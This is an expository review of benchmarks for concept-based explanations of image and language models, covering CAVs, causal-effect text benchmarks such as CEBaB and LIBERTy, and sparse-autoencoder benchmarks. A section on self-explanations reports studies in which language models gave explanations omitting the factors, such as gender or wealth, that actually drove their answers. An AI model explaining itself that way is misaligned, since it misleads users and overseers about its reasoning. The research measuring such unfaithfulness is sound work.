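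One simple method predicts the model's answer from a weighted list of concepts. With the ADE20k dataset, it explained "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With the Pascal dataset, it explained the same answer by "plaything" and "road". Another method, NetDissect, names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

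The CAVs also differed between the two datasets. For 32 concepts common enough in both, the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to a table, so the two directions were almost at right angles on average. Yet both sets of CAVs separated their own images well, with average scores of 92.0 for ADE20k and 88.1 for Pascal, where guessing would score 50.

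One likely reason is that the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images, so a classifier can use different surroundings to find them in each collection. Two such directions might still give similar TCAV scores, but an analyst would have to check whether they do.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data, but admit that few suitable collections exist. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) examines whether an image generator could supply the examples instead. The paper compares CAVs from generated images with CAVs from real photographs, and also examines how the explanations change when concepts are edited out of photographs.

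### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a prediction of "bathroom" by the concepts "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this was plausible by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from the features of an ImageNet network. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images that have a given concept or class above those that don't. They adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts and classes could be compared.

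The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes they are supposed to explain. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, higher than all five of its most important concepts, including "toilet" (39.9), "shower" (18.8) and "bathtub" (11.1). For CUB, the median was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the bird species. CUB's low concept score may also help to explain the poor existence scores, since a CAV can't reliably detect a white throat if the network's features contain little information about it.

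Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in arguing that a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation based on it to be correct, because several unreliable cues can together give a reliable answer. If five independent cues each point to the right class 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. Their result is a stronger objection to explanations that rely on one or two concepts, because a network can hardly recognise bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs if it often fails to detect a bathtub.

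### When the model ignores the intended concept

Any test based on labels could give the wrong result for the wolf classifier that detects snow. If annotators had labelled muzzles and fur but not snow, the false explanation "pointed muzzle, grey fur" would get the full score for existence, and the correct explanation, "snow", would get zero. An explanation may therefore match the labels by coincidence, or fail to match them because the model uses a concept that the annotators didn't label.

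Planted concepts reduce this risk but don't remove it. *CENDRe* (2026), which explains networks that classify signals such as machine vibrations, acknowledges that its tests assume a network trained on planted patterns uses them.

This assumption is less safe when the rules are more complicated. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses images made from 16 abstract patterns, with six rules that define three classes. Each rule mentions eight patterns and might read "A or B, and C or D, but not E, F, G or H". Under such a rule, a pattern's absence can be a legitimate reason for a classification, which the CUB existence metric doesn't allow. But if three patterns are enough to tell the classes apart, a network may check only those three, and an explanation that correctly listed them would look incomplete.

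Other benchmarks from 2026 vary the possible causes of failure. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) generates labelled datasets for concept bottleneck models. Researchers can control the choice of concepts and the quality of the annotations to find out whether a failure comes from the data or from the model's design. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses Sparse Numbers, a benchmark with 1,000 overlapping concepts. In one version, a second concept accompanies the one that defines the class, and the directions of both are known by construction. This removes the doubt about whether a CAV has captured its concept, but a trained network could still rely on either concept.

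The most direct remedy is to test the network before scoring the explanation. Kim and colleagues did this by leaving out the captions, and Yang and Kim did it by removing objects and scenes. If accuracy hardly changes without the planted concept, the network doesn't depend on that concept alone, and an explanation shouldn't be scored lower for giving it little weight.

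## Text benchmarks that compare explanations with causal effects

Some text benchmarks test whether a model uses the intended concept instead of assuming that it does. Researchers change one concept in a text, run the model on both versions and record how much the outputs differ. If the model ignores the concept, the output stays the same, and a faithful explanation should give that concept no importance.

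### The effect of changing one concept

Researchers call this change in output the causal concept effect. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* defined it for a whole population of inputs, as the difference between two averages:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

Here f(X) is the model's output, E is the average over inputs, and do(C = c′) means setting concept C to the value c′ rather than selecting inputs that already have it. The distinction matters because concepts tend to occur together. Suppose a model scores job applications by education alone, and applicants who volunteer also tend to have higher degrees. The average score might be 0.7 for volunteers and 0.5 for everyone else, a difference of 0.2. But adding volunteer work to an application wouldn't change its score, so the causal effect of volunteering is 0.

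For a single text x, the effect is

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x),

where the I stands for "individual" and x′ is the counterfactual, the text as it would have been with C set to c′. If the model scores an application at 0.40 and its counterfactual at 0.55, the effect is 0.15. An analyst can compute this number without looking inside the model, and can then compare it with what an explanation claims about the same concept in the same text.

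The quality of this reference answer depends on x′. Changing one attribute can also change others. For example, an applicant who was ten years older would probably have more work experience. The total effect of age includes the effect of that extra experience, while the direct effect excludes it.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write counterfactual versions of 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The workers changed the verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or unmentioned, and tried to keep everything else constant. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99 per cent of the edits a majority agreed that the edited concept had the intended value.

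Workers also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars, which shows how people respond to each change. The table compares their ratings with those of BERT, a language model trained to predict the stars. It gives the average change in star rating when a verdict goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
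| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

An explanation of BERT has to match the right-hand column. If it put the effect of service at one star, it would be wrong about the model, even though that figure is correct for people.

Abraham and colleagues tested six methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, against a simple baseline called matching. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for a review, matching finds another real review with good service and the same verdicts on food, ambiance and noise, and subtracts one model output from the other. On BERT, this baseline did best overall. Of the six methods, only INLP and S-Learner reached the best score on any of the three error measures. INLP removes a concept from the model's representation, and S-Learner predicts the model's output from concept labels.

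The comparison favoured the baseline, which was given both the change to estimate and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither. TCAV gives the same sensitivity to "food" whether the verdict changes from bad to good or from bad to unmentioned, so it can't accurately estimate both effects. The result is good evidence that such scores are poor estimates of particular effects, but not that the concept directions behind them are wrong.

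### Counterfactuals computed from a causal graph

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reviews are short, that its four concepts form no hierarchy, and that human edits only approximate what would have happened. Their own benchmark uses artificial texts whose origin they control completely:

1. They draw a causal graph that shows which concepts influence which. Each concept gets an equation that computes its value from the concepts that influence it and a random noise term.
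2. A program draws the noise terms and computes the concept values. It also draws a persona, which is a few facts about the fictional author, and a template, which is the outline of a text.
3. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, the persona and the template. It runs at temperature zero, which means that it always picks the most probable next word, so chance plays no part in the wording.
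4. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps every noise term and recomputes the concepts that depend on the change.
5. GPT-4o writes the text again from the new values, with the same persona and template.

In the equations for job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education. Education is 0.4 times the sum of numerical codes for race, age group and gender, plus noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). A woman whose codes add up to 1 and whose noise term is 0.8 gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing the gender to male adds 1 to the sum, so the result becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree.

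The new degree can then affect other concepts. Professional certificates depend on 0.15 times the sum of education and work experience, plus noise. With work experience at 1 and noise of 0.1, the new degree raises the result from 0.40 to 0.55, which rounds to 1, so the male applicant also has certificates. GPT-4o receives the resulting values but not the graph.

| Dataset | Kind of text | What the model predicts | Concepts | Pairs of texts |
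|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 7 | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Forum post about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three levels of suitability | 8 | 998 |

The texts average 310 to 350 words. Each dataset has another 1,500 texts for the models under study and 500 for the explanation methods. None of these additional texts have counterfactuals, because real data rarely include them.

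### Error distance and order-faithfulness

The first of LIBERTy's two scores, the error distance, measures how far an explanation is from the true effect, so zero is a perfect score. Both are vectors with one number per class, and the score averages three distances between them. Cosine distance compares only their directions, the norm difference compares only their lengths, and Euclidean distance depends on both.

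The second score, order-faithfulness, is based on a condition from Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, proposed that an explanation should rank one concept above another only if the first has a larger true effect. For two concept changes in the same text, Toker and colleagues subtract the second effect from the first and do the same with the explanation's scores. The order-faithfulness score is the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign, so a perfect score is 1.

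Suppose there is only one class and two concepts have true effects of 0.30 and 0.10. An explanation gives them scores of 5 and 8. The true difference is +0.20 and the explanation's is −3, so the explanation ranks the concepts in the wrong order. Its scores have errors of 4.7 and 7.9, or 6.3 on average. With a single class, the cosine distance is zero because all the numbers are positive, and the other two distances both equal the score's error. The error distance averages the three distances, so it is two thirds of 6.3, or 4.2.

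| Explanation's scores | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 8 and 5 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 0.20 and 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 |

Swapping the scores corrects the order without changing the error distance. The explanation in the last row is close to both effects but still ranks them in the wrong order. Order-faithfulness is fairer to methods that report importance on their own scale, while error distance is more informative for someone who needs to know how much the output would change.

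### Results on five models

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. Three were small models trained on LIBERTy's data (DeBERTa, T5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen), and two were general language models used with a prompt (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). The table covers the seven methods that explain single texts. The first five are matching methods, which differ in how they choose the most similar text.

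| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, identical predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

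The best-scoring method uses a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the same label as the models it explains. It did best on the DeBERTa model, with an error of 0.16 and an order score of 0.88. On GPT-4o it scored 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than matching on concept probabilities, which scored 0.52 and 0.68. Its large average lead therefore comes mostly from explaining models that had learned the same task from the same data.

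The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because Toker and colleagues applied erasure only to disease detection, where removing a concept has a clear meaning (the patient lacks the symptom), and only to the three small models. For those models on that dataset, the published errors average 0.65 for erasure, 0.59 for generated counterfactuals and 0.29 for the best matching method. Erasure still ranks last, but its order score (0.46) is close to that of generated counterfactuals (0.47).

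Generated counterfactuals had an order score of only 0.10 for Llama on disease detection, where guessing would score about 0.5. Ties probably explain some of the low scores. If neither of two edits changes the model's answer, the explanation ranks the two concepts equally, which counts as a failure whenever their true effects differ.

The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, ranks concepts for a whole dataset. It put 33 to 45 per cent of the pairs of concepts in the right order, depending on the dataset, compared with 78 to 88 per cent for the best matching method. As with the film reviews earlier, a concept's share of the credit can differ from its effect on the output. Even the best method made errors that could matter in practice. The three concepts that most affected GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants were work experience, education and race, but its explanation listed age instead of race.

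### Why the ranking changed

Gat and colleagues used language models to generate counterfactual rewrites of each review in CEBaB. Three versions of this method had average errors of 0.28 to 0.32, lower than the 0.52 to 0.70 for seven kinds of matching.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way people made CEBaB's reference texts. Crowdworkers and language models both edit a short review by changing a few words and leaving the rest alone, so their versions are similar. LIBERTy's references follow equations that the language model has never seen. If asked to change the applicant's gender in the earlier example, the model would have no basis for changing the bachelor's degree to a master's. Gat and colleagues also saw much the same pattern as on CEBaB in a second dataset they built, for which GPT-4 wrote the reference texts, and this fits Toker and colleagues' account.

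But unknown consequences can't fully explain the errors of generated counterfactuals. In the disease dataset, light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect headaches, but changing any of the other five symptoms doesn't affect the rest. Generated counterfactuals should have done well on this dataset, but they did worst on it, with an error of 0.67 and an order score of 0.36.

Information about the causal graph didn't clearly help either. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on job applications and chose one that specifies which concepts must stay fixed and which may change as a consequence. They describe it as the best, but in their table, a prompt that only lists all the concepts has a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57).

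Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o rewrites the whole text for each counterfactual, so details unrelated to the concept can also change. In one published pair, the only concept changed is the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but the second version also mentions opportunities to lead teams. If a model prefers the second applicant, LIBERTy attributes the whole difference to socioeconomic background. A language model making a small edit would have no reason to add that detail. Matching doesn't predict it either, but it averages over three complete texts that GPT-4o wrote in the same way, so such details may partly cancel out.

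The ranking of matching methods also reversed between the two benchmarks. On CEBaB, matching with an encoder trained to predict the star rating did no better than choosing at random among reviews with the right verdict (both had an error of 0.66). On LIBERTy, a similar method ranked first. Imitation of human editing can't explain this reversal, because matching doesn't edit text.

The change in a model's output after a human edit is a real effect of that edit, so Toker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that CEBaB measures only how well a language model imitates human editors, not causal effects. Human edits are the right reference for an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she reworded one sentence. A reference like LIBERTy's is needed to study how a difference in age affects everything in an application, and so its score. The reversals show that a method's rank on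 one kind of reference is weak evidence about its rank on the other.

The LIBERTy results also weaken a theoretical argument for generated counterfactuals. Gat and colleagues proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts correctly on average. The proof assumes that the approximations give the same average prediction as the true intervention, but the LIBERTy results suggest that texts from a language model often don't.

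### What the reference effects leave out

GPT-4o generated LIBERTy's texts but didn't always include the concepts it was supposed to. Thirteen annotators could find or infer 94.2 per cent of the concept values overall, but only 84.7 per cent in job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive information. A model may then seem insensitive to race, for example, only because the text doesn't mention it.

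This matters for another of their conclusions, that general language models respond less to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. In job applications, changing race affected GPT-4o less than the DeBERTa model (0.417 against 0.715, adding up the changes in all class probabilities). But in the interviews with nurses, race affected GPT-4o more than any of the other models (0.724), and all seven concepts had similarly weak effects on Llama. The evidence that the weaker response is specific to demographic concepts is therefore mixed.

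The causal graphs are assumptions too. Toker and colleagues reply that the graph needn't be realistic, because an explanation has to describe the model, not the world. This is a good answer for any single reference effect, but the graph also determines which changes have consequences and how easy it is to find a match, so a different graph could change the ranking of methods.

The graph can also affect what counts as a correct explanation. In the job applications, gender influences suitability only through education and what follows from it. A model that uses the degree and ignores every mention of gender can still show a total effect of gender, because changing the gender sometimes changes the degree. LIBERTy would therefore count an explanation that gave gender zero importance as wrong, even though it would be right for someone checking whether the model treats men and women with the same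 qualifications differently.

Both benchmarks test only concepts that the researchers named in advance, so they can't reveal that a model relies mainly on something else, such as the length of the text. They also measure only effects on outputs, so two models that gave the same answers to every text would have the same reference effects, even if one represented "work experience" as a single direction and the other spread it over many. The matching methods that did best on LIBERTy don't use the model's internals. An accurate estimate of an effect therefore isn't evidence that a method has found how the model represents the concept.

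### Concepts in the explanations that language models write

Language models also explain their own answers in terms of concepts, and researchers can test these explanations in the same way. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials, and still did so in 70 per cent when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations mentioned skills and age, but never gender.

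Matton and colleagues measured such omissions by having GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and then rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. A concept's effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts after the change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero means no shift). They also recorded how often the model's explanations cited the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

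One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. For GPT-4o the results were:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between these columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model pools information from all the questions to stabilize estimates based on so few concepts. GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question couldn't be decided, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model decline to choose when the question included the social labels,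 and that its explanations did not reveal this influence.

Average scores on 30 questions about social bias were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models. On the social bias questions, for example, the 90 per cent intervals run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 had the highest average scores, but it also hid social bias more often than GPT-4o did, which may be the more harmful fault.

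The individual cases are more informative than the averages. In one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, and none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. However, the reference effects rely on edits made by a language model, the technique that did poorly on LIBERTy. Matton and colleagues want each edit to hold all other concepts fixed, so the model doesn't have to predict how the change would affect them. But they report that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in its edits, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

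Another test is to ask a model how it would have answered a changed question, then compare its reply with its actual answer to that question. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), the first evaluation of self-generated counterfactual explanations found that they still perform rather poorly.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a causal test as a training signal. The researchers insert a factor into a prompt, check whether the model's decision changes, and reward the model for mentioning the factor only if the decision changed. This treats influence as either present or absent, so a factor that lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.6 may count as having no influence. The reward also covers only the inserted factors, so a model could learn to report those and still omit others.

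## Benchmarks for concepts found inside language models

CEBaB and LIBERTy start from a short list of named concepts that researchers can change one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model instead yields thousands of unnamed directions, usually called features.

Its training doesn't aim at nameable concepts either. A standard version rewrites an activation x as a longer list h, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from it and minimises

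‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second adds up the sizes of the entries in h, and λ sets how much the SAE pays for using features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an SAE with unlimited features could do this perfectly and still be uninformative. It could give every activation a feature of its own.

Real SAEs have a milder form of the problem, called feature absorption. Every text about a pig is also about a mammal, so an SAE that activates both features is penalised for both. It is penalised less if it learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". A reader who saw "mammal" missing from an explanation would draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Similarly, a feature for words that begin with S may miss an arbitrary 5 per cent of them.

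### Loss recovered and automated naming

Papers that propose a new kind of SAE usually report how many features are active at once and how well x̂ can stand in for x. One measure of the latter is loss recovered. The analyst puts x̂ back into the language model, lets the later layers run, and measures the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). The score is

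(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the normal loss, H* is the loss with x̂, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation.

Suppose these losses are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0. The score is 7.6/8, or 0.95, which is close to perfect even though the 0.4 rise in loss means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a third. The score is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much. With a baseline whose loss was 5.0, the same SAE would score 0.80.

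Loss recovered also doesn't measure what the features stand for, so researchers use automated naming scores for that. In SAEBench's version, GPT-4o-mini reads passages that activate a feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description of the feature. A language model then reads only the description and 14 new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 features.

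Ten of the 14 passages are random, and the other four activate the feature. If none of the random ones activates it, a judge that always answered "no" would score 71 per cent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports a score of 83.9 per cent for a widely used SAE, which is fewer than two more correct answers in 14 than always answering "no" would give. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Naming scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the mix of passages is the same.

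The choice of passages also affects scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments of text and excluded those that activated a feature most strongly. The SAE's features still beat the baselines, but the descriptions evidently fitted strong activations better than weak ones.

### Good names for features of an untrained network

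In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo's randomisation test for heatmaps to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B name 100 features from each SAE. To score a name, they asked the same model to use it to tell passages with the right tokens marked from passages with the wrong ones marked.

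For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell close to chance.

That control suggests an explanation. In an ordinary network, even an untrained one, the word "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector. If an activation is a sparse sum of such vectors, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the amounts z, so an SAE can still find one direction for "Tuesday". The name "fires on Tuesday" is true and easy to write and check, but it describes the text, and the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial examples that this account is plausible, but leave open whether it is the main cause.

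A good naming score is therefore evidence that a feature is readable, but not that training produced it or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues report a difference between trained and random models that the naming scores missed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract concepts would, while in random models they mostly responded to one token or a few. The paper doesn't claim that SAEs find nothing learned.

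The overlap doesn't occur in every model. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier research found a clear gap for single-layer models. But according to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on naming scores and on two other kinds of test.

Researchers still rely on the naming score. *Sparse Transformer* reports 0.866 for the neurons of a language model designed to keep few neurons active, compared with 0.565 for a small ordinary model and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. This is good evidence that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. Repeating the comparison on models with random weights would help show how much of the gain depends on what the model has learned.

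### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because better reconstruction might not mean better concepts. It has eight tests. Loss recovered and the naming score are two of them, and RAVEL, described below, is a third. The others are:

- Sparse probing picks the feature most related to a labelled concept, such as a profession, and measures how well a classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone. Variants use a few features.
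- The absorption test looks for words that a first-letter feature misses and other features cover.
- The unlearning test suppresses features tied to dangerous biology and checks whether the model gets worse at biology questions but not at others.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for instance, profession and gender always go together. The analyst removes the features most related to gender and measures how much better the classifier recognises the profession.
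- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most related to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class suffers.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Google's open model Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features.

Gains in the usual scores did not reliably lead to gains on other tests. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small sets of features inside larger ones so that it learns general and specific concepts together. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the best SAE types at the same sparsity, but at the sparsity levels researchers normally use, it did best on five of the eight tests, including sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL.

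Size had a similar effect. Larger SAEs generally scored better on loss recovered and naming, but most types scored worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits a concept into narrower ones. "Poodle" and "terrier" may each be easier to name than "dog", but an analyst who wants to remove the concept "dog" has to find the features for every breed.

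The Matryoshka SAE's advantage in spurious correlation removal did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model representing professions and other tested concepts less well. They also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a high rank in SAEBench shows only that an SAE does better than other SAEs.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least 500 examples of each. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone and position.

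Suppose a method identifies certain features as encoding a city's continent. The analyst runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the values of those features. The analyst then gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the features' values for Paris with those for Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

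RAVEL averages a cause score, the share of answers that change as they should, and an isolation score, the share of other answers that stay the same. Because the replacement values come from a real input, the test is less arbitrary than setting a feature to zero, though a mixture of activations for Paris and Tokyo may still be unlike any natural activation.

On the language model Llama2-7B, SAEs scored 48.6 per cent for entities that were not in the training data and 46.8 per cent for new prompts. The best method, MDAS, which learns directions from examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1 and 65.6 per cent. A feature with no effect would score about 50 per cent, slightly better than the SAEs, because it would change none of the answers it was meant to change but leave all the others intact.

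But these were early SAEs trained on sentences from Wikipedia, and imperfect reconstruction alone can change the model's answers. SAEBench uses two of RAVEL's five kinds of entity and selects features by training directly on the cause and isolation scores. In Chanin's runs of this procedure, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features scored 70.6 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues report 87 per cent for a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples. Better SAEs and better feature selection could both explain the improvement over 2024.

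A low score can also result from the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had difficulty separating country from language, so Llama2-7B may not store them separately.

### Synthetic features and an audit of SAEBench

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from features they choose themselves. In one version, the features are 16,384 random directions. Each activation is the sum of the few directions that are active, each scaled by some amount. Many of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as a "pig" feature would require a "mammal" feature. An SAE receives only the sums, and the analyst checks how closely its directions match the true ones. They found that one type, the Matching Pursuit SAE, improved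 its reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, used these data to audit the benchmark. He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations, ran equivalents of three SAEBench tests on them, and measured how well the scores correlated with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. He also ran the original tests five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with different random seeds, to find out how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable.

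| Test | Score of the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | – |
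| Automated naming | 0.839 | 0.016 | – |

When Chanin removed 500 features, better SAEs got lower scores for spurious correlation removal. When he removed 10, scores correlated well with SAE quality, but an SAE built from the true features still ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation of 0.60 for targeted probe perturbation is misleading, because it was even higher (0.71) on features that the SAEs were too small to learn. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests also fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using either test.

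RAVEL and the naming score need real language, so artificial activations can't validate them. The artificial data are also built on the same assumption as SAEs, that concepts are directions that add together in varying amounts. As with BAM, a pass under such favourable conditions guarantees little about real models.

In another experiment, Chanin compared four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the versions that were larger than chance variation, and four of those seven were the reconstruction measures that SAEBench was meant to improve on. Reconstruction is easy to measure precisely, but it may not be the right thing to measure. SAEBench's finding about Matryoshka SAEs still has some support after the audit, because it also rests on RAVEL and sparse probing. But researchers mostly compare similar SAEs, and small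 differences in their scores are weak evidence that one is better.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, detection and steering. Detection is deciding whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering is changing the model's activations so that its answers include the concept. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

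The simplest competing method is difference-in-means, which averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. This and the other supervised methods could learn from up to 144 labelled examples per concept.

For detection, the score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0.

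| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its automated name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The two SAE rows show how much the results depend on the names given to features. The 500 concepts were automatically generated names of SAE features, yet the named feature was often a poor detector of its own concept. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature instead, detection was almost as good as with the best methods. They accept that the poor results are partly due to the naming procedure, which favours single words over abstract ideas.

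Detection was also easy, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the model represents a concept. Steering requires more than detection, since the linear classifier's direction detected concepts very well but hardly influenced the output. Choosing a better detector did not improve the SAE's steering either.

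Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs can do much better when their features are better named. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that fired on posts with a given tag. After discarding features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench, steering with these features did almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

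The reply shows that some SAE features steer well and that poor names had hidden this. It doesn't overturn AxBench, because the two studies choose concepts differently. Wu and colleagues start with a concept and need a feature for it, as would anyone who wants to steer towards a particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen keep only concepts for which they have found a promising feature. They also tune the steering strength for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all, but Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for every concept.

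### Testing features or explaining decisions

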